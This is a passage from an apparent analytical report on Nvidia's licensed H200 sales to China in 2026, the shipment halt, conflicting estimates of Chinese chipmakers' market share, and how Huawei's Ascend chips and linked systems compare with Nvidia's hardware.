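| July 26, 2026 | $89.0 billion | Less than $0.9 billion | Under 1% |
| October 25, 2026 | $107.6 billion | $2.4 billion | About 2.2% |
| January 31, 2027 | Not yet reported | None in the forecast | – |

The October quarter was by far the best for the H200 in China, but it brought in only about half of the $4.6 billion that Nvidia had earned from the H20 in the last quarter before Washington restricted that chip. Even so, the sales were a surprise, because Nvidia's August forecast had assumed no revenue from data center chips in China. The company expected total revenue of $108 billion and took in $115.8 billion, and the licensed sales account for about 30% of the difference.

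At $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 chips, more than four times the 20,000 that the Financial Times reported in August. Reuters reported the revenue alongside its own figure of about 10,000 chips for each of several companies but did not reconcile the two. *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, also gives the $2.4 billion without breaking it down by product or number of chips.

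Timing probably explains much of the gap. The Financial Times published its story less than four weeks into a thirteen-week quarter and reported that more companies were about to receive chips. If nine companies had each taken 10,000 by late October, the total would be 90,000, almost exactly what the revenue implies. Washington had licensed enough buyers for that. However, Reuters' source spoke of "several" major internet companies, which more naturally means four or five than nine.

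Some of the chips that Nvidia sold may also have stayed in Hong Kong. A chip that a Chinese company had bought and left in a warehouse there could still count toward Nvidia's China sales. In that case, customers already owned part of the stock of 600,000, but it can only have been a small part. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China over the two quarters totaled less than $3.3 billion, enough for about 122,000 chips at the order price, and some of those had gone to the mainland.

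The $27,000 price dates from the start of the year, and customers may have paid a different price in the autumn. If Nvidia passed the whole 25% tariff on to them, the price would be about $33,750 and the number of chips about 71,000. If the $2.4 billion also included complete servers or networking equipment, the number would be lower still. But a higher price alone cannot explain the difference from the August reports, because $2.4 billion for 20,000 chips would be $120,000 per chip, more than sellers were asking on the unofficial market.

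Nvidia probably sold 60,000 to 90,000 H200s to Chinese customers in the October quarter. That would be less than half of the 200,000 that The Information gave as the upper limit for Beijing's approvals.

### The halt

On Nvidia's November 17 earnings call, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data center products to China and that its forecast did not include any. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters. Kress had become interim chief executive the week before, after Jensen Huang resigned.

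*Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) and *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reported the same facts. The Bloomberg story also quotes Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed chair, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". This is a general remark about the company's situation and gives no reason for the halt. The US government issued its rule on remote access to chips in the same week, but Kress did not connect the two in the reported remarks.

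Nvidia's statement that it was no longer shipping is firmer evidence than its forecast without China, because it describes what the company was already doing. Nvidia had also left China out of its August forecast, and then sold $2.4 billion there. It is still unclear what will happen to the chips in Hong Kong. Chinese companies could still bring any they already own to the mainland if the NDRC approves, without a new shipment by Nvidia. For the rest, Nvidia would have to resume sales or find buyers elsewhere.

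The halt also makes it harder to judge Beijing's intentions. Some analysts had expected China to admit a limited number of H200s for training, then reduce imports as Chinese production grew. Nvidia's sales instead rose at least 2.7-fold from one quarter to the next, which might have meant that Beijing was starting to open the market further. But sales remained well within the limit reported by The Information, and Beijing had still not approved large imports in early November. Another quarter of sales might have made the direction of its policy clearer. Now that Nvidia has stopped shipping, it will be impossible to tell from low deliveries in the coming months whether Beijing would have let in more.

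Nvidia has not stopped doing business in China altogether. Kress's statement covers only licensed Hopper products. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with US export rules. Their combined list price was over $35 billion, nearly fifteen times the licensed Hopper sales of the October quarter. The H200 orders of January were even larger, and most of those chips never reached the companies that ordered them. Still, the new orders suggest that China's largest internet companies had not lost interest in Nvidia's hardware.

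## The forecast that Chinese chips would take 90% of the market

On August 10, 2026, about a week before news broke of the first sizeable H200 deliveries, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese chips would take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market that year. *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, published by Tom's Hardware on August 18, reported the forecast three days before the same site declared the H200 too late. But in October another research firm, IDC, reported that Nvidia had shipped more AI chips in China than any other company in the first half of the year, with 34% of the market. Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, had said in May that its share was zero.

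The figures conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different sets of chips and are in different units. It is hard to tell from any of them what Chinese companies would buy if they could choose freely.

### What IDC counted

Most statements about the market share Chinese chipmakers have already won come from IDC's count for 2025. Reuters reviewed the IDC report, and Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) carries the Reuters story. Companies shipped about 4 million accelerator cards in China that year. Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million, or 55%, and Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million, or 41%. Huawei's 812,000 made up roughly half of the Chinese total. Tom's Hardware later credited a table of 2025 shipments to TrendForce, but its figures match IDC's for every company, so it is probably not an independent count.

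By the first half of 2026, the gap between Nvidia and Huawei had nearly closed. According to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), IDC counted 678,000 accelerators from Nvidia, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and 572,000 from Huawei, up from just over 300,000.

| Company | Chips shipped in 2025 | Share in 2025 | Share in January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
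| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | 7% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | – |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | 4% |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 2% | 3% |

*AI芯片行业* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 中金在线, puts the combined share of all Chinese makers in the first half at about 64%. That may be too high. The five Chinese companies in the table had 47% between them, so the other six that IDC tracks would need to average nearly 3% each, about as much as Hygon. MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, the next largest in 2025, had less than 2% each that year. A Chinese majority is still plausible, and *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) had already reported one in July.

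Chinese production clearly grew, so Nvidia's decline explains only part of the shift. IDC's growth rates imply that total shipments rose by about 5% from the first half of 2025, even though Nvidia's fell by more than half a million chips. Other companies, most of them Chinese, therefore more than made up for the drop in Nvidia's shipments, though not necessarily for the lost computing power.

### Huawei's Chinese rivals

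The chipmakers ranked behind Huawei are much smaller, and two of them belong to large internet companies. T-Head, Alibaba's chip design unit, had a 7% share, or about 140,000 chips in six months. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in March that T-Head's annualized revenue had reached roughly 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion), according to 虎嗅网's *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Baidu owns Kunlunxin and wants to list it separately at a valuation of about $50 billion. Both companies test their chips on their own services before selling them to others.

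Cambricon is an independent company. TrendForce News' *China’s AI Chip Makers Make Waves* reports that its revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2026, to 6.0 billion yuan, and that ByteDance, reportedly its largest customer, has placed advance orders for 200,000 chips. If IDC's 5% figure is right, Cambricon shipped only about 100,000 chips in total in that half-year. Hygon expected higher revenue, 8.5 to 9.3 billion yuan, but it also sells ordinary server processors.

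Moore Threads is even smaller, with first-half revenue of $257 million, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). When its chief executive, Zhang Jianzhong, announced a new AI chip, he said there would be "no more need to wait for advanced products from overseas", Tom's Hardware reported. But the company's sales are still tiny compared with Nvidia's former sales in China.

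Cambricon's accounts also give a rough idea of how much unit counts can mislead. Its revenue works out at about 60,000 yuan ($8,900) per chip, a third of the $27,000 that Chinese companies agreed to pay for an H200. The two chips count equally in unit sales, even though an H200 brings in about three times as much revenue.

### Chips, revenue and the missing Nvidia products

Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) stresses that IDC's figures "represent units shipped, not computing capacity or revenue". Nvidia had delivered almost no H200s in China by July, so it is unclear what the other 678,000 Nvidia chips in IDC's figures were.

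凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) reports that IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's 34% share, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. Washington does not license these or other Blackwell chips for China, so any that arrived would have been smuggled. The rest could have been leftover H20s or weaker cards that need no license. It is also unclear which products made up the 2.2 million cards counted for 2025. At 2024 prices, the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter before the April 2025 restriction would account for only a fraction of them.

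Huang's figure of zero makes sense if it refers to Nvidia's authorized sales of advanced AI chips. In an interview quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press story, he said Nvidia had "about 95% market share" before the controls. Neither figure has a published method. Huang also had a commercial reason to make the fall look as steep as possible, because he was arguing that the controls had handed a $50 billion market to Huawei.

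The investment research firm Bernstein made the other widely quoted forecast. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reports that Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall from 66% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, with Huawei at roughly 50% and AMD at around 12%, which leaves about 80% for Chinese companies. The story appeared on December 5, 2025, three days before Trump approved the H200, so the forecast cannot be evidence that Chinese buyers had looked at the chip and turned it down.

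Bernstein was probably measuring revenue, though the reports do not give the unit. TMTPost puts Bernstein's estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share at 54%, while Tom's Hardware puts it at 40%. The 40% figure fits better with Li's *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*, which cites a Bernstein estimate. IDC counted 2.7 Nvidia chips for every Huawei chip that year. Bernstein and IDC could both be right if Nvidia's total included many cheap cards, or if Bernstein left out chips that reached China unofficially.

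According to Aigazine, a minor website, Bernstein estimates the market at $37 billion in 2025 and $69 billion in 2027, and Huawei's accelerator revenue at about $12 billion in 2026. These figures are hard to reconcile with Bernstein's market shares. If Huawei's $12 billion were half the market, the whole market would be $24 billion in 2026, well below the $37 billion given for 2025. The market totals may be based on what Chinese companies want to buy, and the shares on what suppliers can deliver.

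| Period | Who made the figure | Unit | Chinese share | Nvidia's share | Smuggled chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | IDC, count | Chips | 41% | 55% | Unclear |
| January–June 2026 | IDC, count | Chips | Up to 64% | 34% | Unclear |
| 2026 | Bernstein, forecast | Probably revenue | About 80% | 8% | Not stated |
| 2026 | TrendForce, August forecast | Not stated | Nearly 90% | – | Not stated |
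| May 2026 | Jensen Huang, statement | Not stated | – | Zero | Probably excluded |

All of these figures describe the market inside China, so they presumably leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. None of them measures computing power, which matters most to a company training a model.

Suppose buyers acquire 100 chips, 90 domestic and 10 foreign, so domestic chips have 90% of the market. If each foreign chip is three times as fast as a domestic one, the domestic chips provide 90 units of computing power and the foreign chips 30, so the domestic share of computing power is 90 out of 120, or 75%. If the buyers also rent ten of the same foreign chips abroad, the domestic market share stays at 90%, but the domestic share of the computing power they use falls to 90 out of 150, or 60%.

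The effect is stronger at lower shares. If Chinese makers shipped 64% of the chips in the first half of 2026, foreign chips that were at least 1.8 times as fast on average would have provided more than half of the computing power. If they were three times as fast, the Chinese share of computing power would be 37%. But if most of Nvidia's 678,000 chips were weak cards, Chinese makers could have provided well over 64% of the computing power. Nobody can calculate the real figure from IDC's count without a list of products.

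### Whether 90% is still within reach

By IDC's count, Chinese makers can no longer reach 90% in 2026. IDC expects total shipments to grow by 19% this year, which would take them from 4 million to about 4.76 million. Nvidia's first-half shipments alone would make up 14% of that total, so the Chinese share could not exceed 86% even if no foreign company shipped another chip this year. Nvidia's share also could not fall to the 8% that Bernstein forecast.

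IDC also expects foreign shipments to continue. It divides accelerators into GPUs, the general-purpose type that Nvidia makes, and more specialized designs such as Huawei's. According to Radar Digital, GPU shipments fell by 26% in the first half of 2026, but IDC expects a fall of only 9% for the whole year. It must therefore expect more GPU shipments in the second half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025. Nvidia made about two thirds of the GPUs shipped in the first half, so it would probably account for part of that recovery.

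TrendForce's forecast could still come true, because it covers only "high-end" chips, and many Chinese accelerators may fall outside that category. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, expected in *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) that Chinese companies would ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese accelerators of all kinds in 2025, nearly twice as many.

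If 2.123 million chips were 90% of the high-end market, foreign companies would sell about 236,000. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China by late October amounted to at most about 122,000 H200s at the order price. A Chinese share of 90% is therefore believable for high-end chips bought through authorized channels, though counting smuggled Blackwell servers would lower it. The comparison is approximate because TrendForce, according to Tom's Hardware, expects Chinese high-end shipments to grow by a little over 83%, much less than DIGITIMES expects.

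Narrower definitions can also lower the Chinese share. Besides its 64% figure for all AI chips, 中金在线 gives a forecast that Chinese makers will have just 9.6% of the general-purpose GPU market in 2026. A headline saying that Chinese chips "dominate" the market could therefore be badly wrong about some categories even if it is true of others.

### From market share to preference

Even an exact count would not show that Chinese companies prefer Chinese chips, because they could not freely buy the alternatives. Washington kept the H200 out of China for nearly all of 2025, Beijing blocked or rationed it in 2026, and Nvidia's best chips stayed off limits throughout.

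TrendForce's earlier forecast is the best evidence that access mattered. TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (December 2025) predicted that Chinese chips would take about 50% of the high-end market in 2026 and that imports such as the H200 and AMD's MI325 would take nearly 30%. TrendForce considered the H200 better than China's domestic chips and expected cloud companies and server makers to buy it aggressively if sales went well. By August, after checking with suppliers, TrendForce considered H200 shipments "highly uncertain" and had raised its forecast for the Chinese share to nearly 90%.

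The forecast rose by 40 points, but the like-for-like increase may be only about 20. The December figures add up to only 80%, and the missing 20% may be chips that Chinese cloud companies design for themselves, which the August forecast appears to count as domestic. Better Chinese chips and faster production may explain some of the increase. But TrendForce had called the H200 very attractive when it expected imports to take nearly 30% of the market, and the obvious change since then was that the H200 had not arrived.

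Buyers' behavior before the import block supports the same conclusion. Many Chinese technology companies favored Nvidia's and AMD's deliberately weakened chips while they could get them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. More recently, Chinese executives told Bloomberg that domestic products made up 30% of their accelerator spending and that they expected the share to rise to 46% over the following 12 months, according to TrendForce News' *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*.

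So these companies were planning to spend more than half of their accelerator budgets on foreign products even after another year of shifting to Chinese ones, which suggests they had not lost interest in Nvidia. But executives also base budgets on what they expect officials to allow and what suppliers can deliver. A survey of companies may also miss the government agencies that buy mostly Chinese hardware.

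Some demand for Chinese chips is probably genuine. 虎嗅网 reports that chips designed around a particular model can do 1.5 to 3 times as much work per unit of energy as a general-purpose GPU, and cut the cost of computing by more than 35%. Alibaba or Baidu might well choose such a chip for inference even if H200s were available at the list price. It also reports that demand for Chinese accelerators is more than ten times supply and that customers wait over a year for delivery. With a queue that long, a supplier with H200s could find buyers without taking any sales from Huawei.

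### If the market stays closed

A defender of the "too late" argument can accept all this and reply that companies' preferences hardly matter, because Beijing decides what they may buy. In 2025, local governments built computing centers across the country, many of them under implicit instructions to "buy Chinese", according to Khaleej Times. Tom's Hardware has also reported a draft plan for a $295 billion national network of data centers in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese. Purchases like these guarantee Huawei and its Chinese rivals a large share of the market, however good the H200 is. Nvidia loses the same revenue whether a buyer chooses a better chip or Chinese customs blocks the H200.

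This is a strong reply about Nvidia's prospects, and it means the 90% forecast could be right without being much evidence of how good the chips are. But a share that depends on an import block lasts only as long as the government is willing to put Chinese companies at a disadvantage to American competitors, which can buy Nvidia's newest products. Officials have already made concessions on training, where the domestic chips were weakest. They had to withdraw demands that companies use Chinese chips for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles*, and in July they agreed to let in limited numbers of H200s for it.

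Chinese chips are already competitive for inference, so Beijing can favor them there with less harm to its AI companies than in training, and some buyers might keep them even if Nvidia's chips could enter China freely. Huawei's position in training is less secure because it depends more on how close its Ascend chips come to the H200.

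## Huawei's Ascend chips compared with the H200

When the first sizeable batches of H200s reached China in August 2026, Huawei had no chip on sale in quantity that matched them. It fell short by about a quarter to two thirds, depending on the task. Its two main AI chips at the time were the Ascend 910C, from 2025, and the newer 950PR. The 950DT, designed for training and fitted with faster memory, only began to appear in the autumn.

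### The chips on paper

| | H20 | H200 | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | B300 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 148 | 989 | 752 | 486 | About 500† | 2,500 |
| Speed at 8 bits | 296 | 1,979 | 752 | 919 | 1,000† | 5,000 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,800 | 12,000 | 7,800 | 8,000† | 54,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 | 128 | 128 | 144† | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 4.0† | 8.0 |
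| Link speed (terabytes per second) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.0† | 2.0† | 1.8 |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 700 | 600 | – | 1,200 |
| Volume shipments | 2024 | 2024 | Early 2025 | Early 2026 | Late 2026 or early 2027† | 2025 |

Computing speeds are in trillions of dense operations per second, and link speeds are totals for both directions. A dagger marks figures based on Huawei's advance announcements. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its 16-bit speed appears in both rows.

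The announced figures come mainly from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu (2025), who promised 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second from each of the two 950 chips. The finished 950PR is a little slower. *Ascend 910*, a page on Glenn Lockwood's website, reproduces a Huawei white paper that lists 919 trillion for the full chip and 804 trillion for a version with 28 cores instead of 32. Huawei used the 28-core version in the Atlas 350, an accelerator card that went on sale on March 20, 2026. The 950DT uses the same silicon, so it may also fall short of its announced speed.

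By TPP, the 950PR is about 35% slower than its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shrank the chip's two main pieces of silicon from about 665 to 400 square millimeters each, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. But the 950 series can calculate with 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. The 950PR is therefore 22% faster than the 910C for models that can run at 8 bits, though 35% slower for those that need 16.

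### Why peak speed misleads

Huawei says the Atlas 350 is 2.87 times as fast as the H20 in 4-bit work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. The H20 has no 4-bit mode, so Huawei must have compared the Atlas 350's 4-bit speed with some other measure of the H20's speed. At 8 bits, which both chips support, the Atlas 350's peak speed is 2.7 times the H20's. But the H20 reads its memory nearly three times as fast, so it can still be faster for some work.

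A chip's arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, the first stage, when a model processes the whole prompt, while memory bandwidth usually limits decoding, when the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

DeepSeek's R1 reads roughly 37 gigabytes of weights for each token at one byte per weight. The H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most about 130 tokens per second for one user (4,800 / 37). The same calculation gives limits of about 86 for the 910C and 43 for the 950PR.

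Batching, or serving many users with each reading of the weights, raises total tokens per second until the arithmetic units are fully busy. Each token takes 74 billion operations, at two per weight, so the H200's 1,979 trillion operations per second allow about 26,700 tokens per second across all users.

| Chip | Tokens per second for one user | Most tokens per second for all users | Users needed to reach that total |
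|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 108 | 4,000 | 37 |
| H200 | 130 | 26,700 | 206 |
| Ascend 910C | 86 | 10,200 | 118 |
| Ascend 950PR | 43 | 12,400 | 287 |
| Ascend 950DT | 108 | 13,500 | 125 |

These are upper limits, partly because the chip also has to read each user's conversation from memory. Models like R1 consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Different users' tokens need different experts, so a batch of 50 makes the chip read more than 37 gigabytes. R1 is also too large for any one of these chips, so an operator has to spread it over several.

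The 950PR delivers a third of the H200's output with few users and nearly half with very many. The 910C's share falls from two thirds to below 40% as more users are batched together, because the H200 can switch to 8-bit arithmetic.

The 950PR is much better suited to prefill than to decoding. Processing a 10,000-token prompt takes about 740 trillion operations, which would take 0.37 seconds on an H200, 0.8 seconds on a 950PR and 2.5 seconds on an H20. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems. Epoch AI compares it to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 graphics card, which has the same memory bandwidth and similar 4-bit speed. The 950PR's closest Nvidia competitor in China may therefore be the RTX Pro 5500, from the same line, which ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered by the million.

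### The 60% figure

In the best-known measurement of a Huawei chip, the 910C delivered about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H200 but slower memory. Press reports usually describe this as an inference result. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) attributes it to DeepSeek's own testing but does not say when DeepSeek ran the test, which model it used or what it measured.

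Those details matter because the expected result depends on the workload. The 910C has 76% of the H100's 16-bit speed and about 97% of its memory bandwidth. If DeepSeek measured decoding for a few users, 60% is a poor result that suggests weak software. If it measured prefill with the H100 in 8-bit mode, 60% would be surprisingly good, because the expected figure based on the specifications is only 38%.

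Blablová and Rahman convert the ratio into a speed by taking 60% of the H100's theoretical 989 trillion operations per second. That gives 593 trillion, or about 80% of the 910C's peak. But they also cite tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the H100 reached only 700 to 750 trillion. Sixty percent of that is 420 to 450 trillion, less than 60% of the 910C's peak. The lower estimate is more plausible, since the higher one would mean the 910C used its hardware more fully than the H100, despite Nvidia's much more mature software.

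DeepSeek's figure is also from 2025 or earlier, and it covers only the 910C. The available performance figures for the 950 series come from Huawei or from reports of its claims. TrendForce reports a claim that the 950PR generates multimodal output, such as images, up to 60% faster than the H20. That is far less than the 950PR's 2.7-fold advantage in peak speed, and the H20 is one of Nvidia's weakest data-center chips.

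### Linking hundreds of chips

Huawei compensates for slower chips by connecting more of them. If the links are fast enough, many weak chips can do the work of a few strong ones.

Huawei launched a system of this kind in March 2025. It connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks and is best known as the CloudMatrix 384, the name of the cloud service that runs on it. By September 2025 Huawei had installed more than 300 of the systems for over 20 customers, according to Xu. Nvidia's equivalent at the time, the NVL72, connected 72 Blackwell chips in one rack.

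| | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia NVL72 | Huawei's total relative to Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 times |
| 16-bit speed (quadrillion operations per second) | 289 | 162 | 1.8 times |
| Memory (terabytes) | 49 | 14 | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 times |
| Power for the AI chips alone (kilowatts) | 269 | 72 | 3.7 times |
| Speed per watt (trillion operations per second) | 1.1 | 2.25 | 0.5 times |

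These totals are Blablová and Rahman's per-chip figures for the 910C and the B200, a Blackwell chip slightly older than the B300, multiplied by the number of chips in each system. Huawei says its system performs up to 300 quadrillion operations per second. The power figures exclude ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. Including them would probably widen the efficiency gap, because Huawei's system needs optical links between its 16 racks, while Nvidia's uses short copper cables within a single rack.

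The CloudMatrix was therefore nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's rack but used at least twice as much electricity for the same amount of calculation. An operator with cheap power and plenty of floor space might accept that, but one with a fixed supply of electricity would get at most half as much computing from it as from Nvidia's equipment.

The larger system had an advantage in communication. Epoch AI explains that every chip in the CloudMatrix can send 400 gigabytes per second to any other without causing congestion. A chip in Nvidia's rack can send 900, but only to the other 71 chips in the rack, and traffic leaving the rack slows to about 100. In a job that needs 300 closely connected chips, the chips could therefore exchange data faster on Huawei's system.

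With a mixture-of-experts model, for example, an operator can spread the experts over hundreds of chips. Each chip then holds fewer experts and has fewer weights to read, which helps to make up for the 910C's slower memory.

### From 384 chips to 8,192

The CloudMatrix comparison is more than a year out of date. Huawei's newer system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets that cover 1,000 square meters. Xu said its speed at 8-bit precision was 8 exaflops, or 8 quintillion operations per second, which he said was 6.7 times the speed of the system Nvidia planned for the second half of 2026.

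But that comparison sets 160 cabinets against a single Nvidia rack. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* compares floor space instead. Huawei's 160 cabinets deliver 16 exaflops at 4 bits, while five of the Nvidia racks deliver 18. Huawei's system is bigger, but it does not deliver more computing for the same floor space.

Epoch AI says Huawei connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024, and eight groups in the full system. Neighboring chips communicate quickly, but messages between distant ones cross several shared connections that may be congested. The announced link speed of 2 terabytes per second, or 1 in each direction, is how fast a chip can exchange data with the network, and data may reach a distant chip more slowly. Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how the network performs when all the chips communicate at once.

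Xu forecast that Huawei's Atlas 950 would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system. Because it has 21 times as many chips, this implies that each 950DT would do only about 80% as much training work as a 910C, even though Huawei presents the 950DT as its training chip. Slower 16-bit arithmetic, time lost in communication, or both would explain the shortfall. For inference, Xu forecast a 26.5-fold improvement, or about 24% more per chip, with the help of 4-bit arithmetic. Xu did not name the models behind these forecasts.

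Huawei expects customers to train on the new system soon. Xu said in a question-and-answer session on September 17, 2026, that the 950DT systems were still in testing, that training results were "pretty good" and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027 (LiveNews.co.nz, *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era*, 2026). Huawei was also deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards, which would consist of about 31 of the 8,192-chip systems.

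If Huawei completes that cluster, the cluster's theoretical 8-bit speed will equal that of about 129,000 H200s. That is slightly more than the most Nvidia could have sold to China under license by late October, judging by its revenue and the order price. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so the cluster would use most of the year's supply.

The clusters that had opened by November were much smaller. China Telecom and Huawei started a 950DT cluster in Shanghai in September with room for 1,024 chips, and another cluster opened in the southern city of Shantou in November to run AI models for foreign customers. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) puts the cost of the Shantou cluster at about $150 million. Huawei's cloud division also planned to rent out Ascend 950 clusters in China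 from September 30 and abroad from November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

### When Huawei expects to catch up with the H200

Huawei's next training chip, the 960DT, would match the H200's computing speed and have twice its memory bandwidth. Dunya News' *China's Huawei to launch two new AI chips in 2027* (2026) reports that Huawei first planned the 960 series for the end of 2027, but in September 2026 it moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027 and scheduled the 960PR, a chip for prefill, for the third quarter.

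| Chip | Planned release | Speed at 8 bits | Speed at 4 bits | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200, for comparison | 2024 | 1,979 | – | 141 | 4.8 |
| Ascend 960DT | Early 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14,000 | 288 | 14.4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 28,000 | 384 | 38.4 |

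ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026) lists Huawei's plans, with speeds in trillions of operations per second. Compared with the plan Xu presented a year earlier, Huawei has raised the 970's 4-bit speed from 8,000 to 14,000 but lowered its 8-bit speed from 4,000 to 3,600. That change favors inference over training, because 4-bit numbers are often accurate enough for inference.

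The same shift probably explains why the speed quoted for Huawei's next linked system is now twice what Huawei announced in 2025. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the system will have 15,488 chips and reach 120 exaflops. If each chip runs at the 960PR's 4-bit speed, the total is 124 exaflops. The apparent doubling would then not benefit anyone training at 8 or 16 bits.

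Huawei's 950PR went on sale in the first quarter of 2026, as promised. The 950DT has been slower to arrive in quantity. Large-scale supply is due to begin only months before the 960DT's new date, and Huawei may be able to deliver only small numbers of the 960DT in early 2027.

The 960DT may also be hard to manufacture. Epoch AI expects Huawei's supplier to make the 950 and 960 with the same process, which packs transistors about half as densely as the one Nvidia's supplier uses for its latest chips. Huawei would therefore have to double the speed mainly by putting larger or more pieces of silicon in each package, and each added piece raises the chance of a defect. Huawei eventually plans to stack layers of circuits instead, but not in an Ascend chip until 2030.

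Even if Huawei meets its targets, it will be catching up with the H200, which Nvidia released in 2024. The B300 is already 6.75 times as fast as the 950 series at 4 bits, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei's best chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Chinese companies could soon have a domestic equivalent of the H200, but their American competitors would be using far better chips by then.

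### Which work Ascend chips can take over

Dividing the H200's specifications by those of an Ascend chip gives the number of Ascend chips needed to replace one H200, assuming equally good software and no time lost in communication between chips.

| Work | Main limit | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers for a few users | Memory bandwidth | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
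| Processing long prompts, or training, at 8 bits | Arithmetic | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Training at 16 bits | Arithmetic | 1.3 | 2.0 | About 2 |

Most inference can move to Huawei's chips. The 950DT nearly matches the H200 at generating answers and has slightly more memory. If it costs about $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides about 13% more memory bandwidth per dollar than an H200 at $27,000. The 950PR can handle prompts and recommendation systems, but doing so takes more electricity. Matching one H200's 8-bit speed would take about two and a half Atlas 350 cards, which together draw nearly 1,500 watts, compared with the H200's 700.

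The substitution works less well when electricity or space is scarce, and for small companies without engineers to adapt their software. A company that needs a single eight-chip server also gains nothing from Huawei's ability to link thousands of chips.

Training is harder to move to Ascend chips, especially for the largest models. Based on peak 16-bit speeds, ByteDance or Tencent could replace its August batch of about 10,000 H200s with about 13,000 910Cs or 20,000 950DTs for training. But the chips would also have to run for weeks without frequent failures, which peak speeds don't predict. According to Blablová and Rahman, the training runs Huawei had disclosed as of July 2025 each used only several thousand Ascend chips.

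Xu expects many Chinese companies to train on 950DT systems in 2027. Until they do so at scale, Huawei's chips are unproven as a replacement for the H200 in large training runs. When the H200s arrived in August, Chinese companies already had usable alternatives for inference, but Huawei did not expect to supply its new training systems in volume for several more months.

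## DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips

Huawei's chips can replace the H200 only where a company's software runs well on them. DeepSeek has published code and figures that show what moving that software involves. On December 1, 2026, it released the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. DeepSeek has had less success with training, and reportedly failed to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025.

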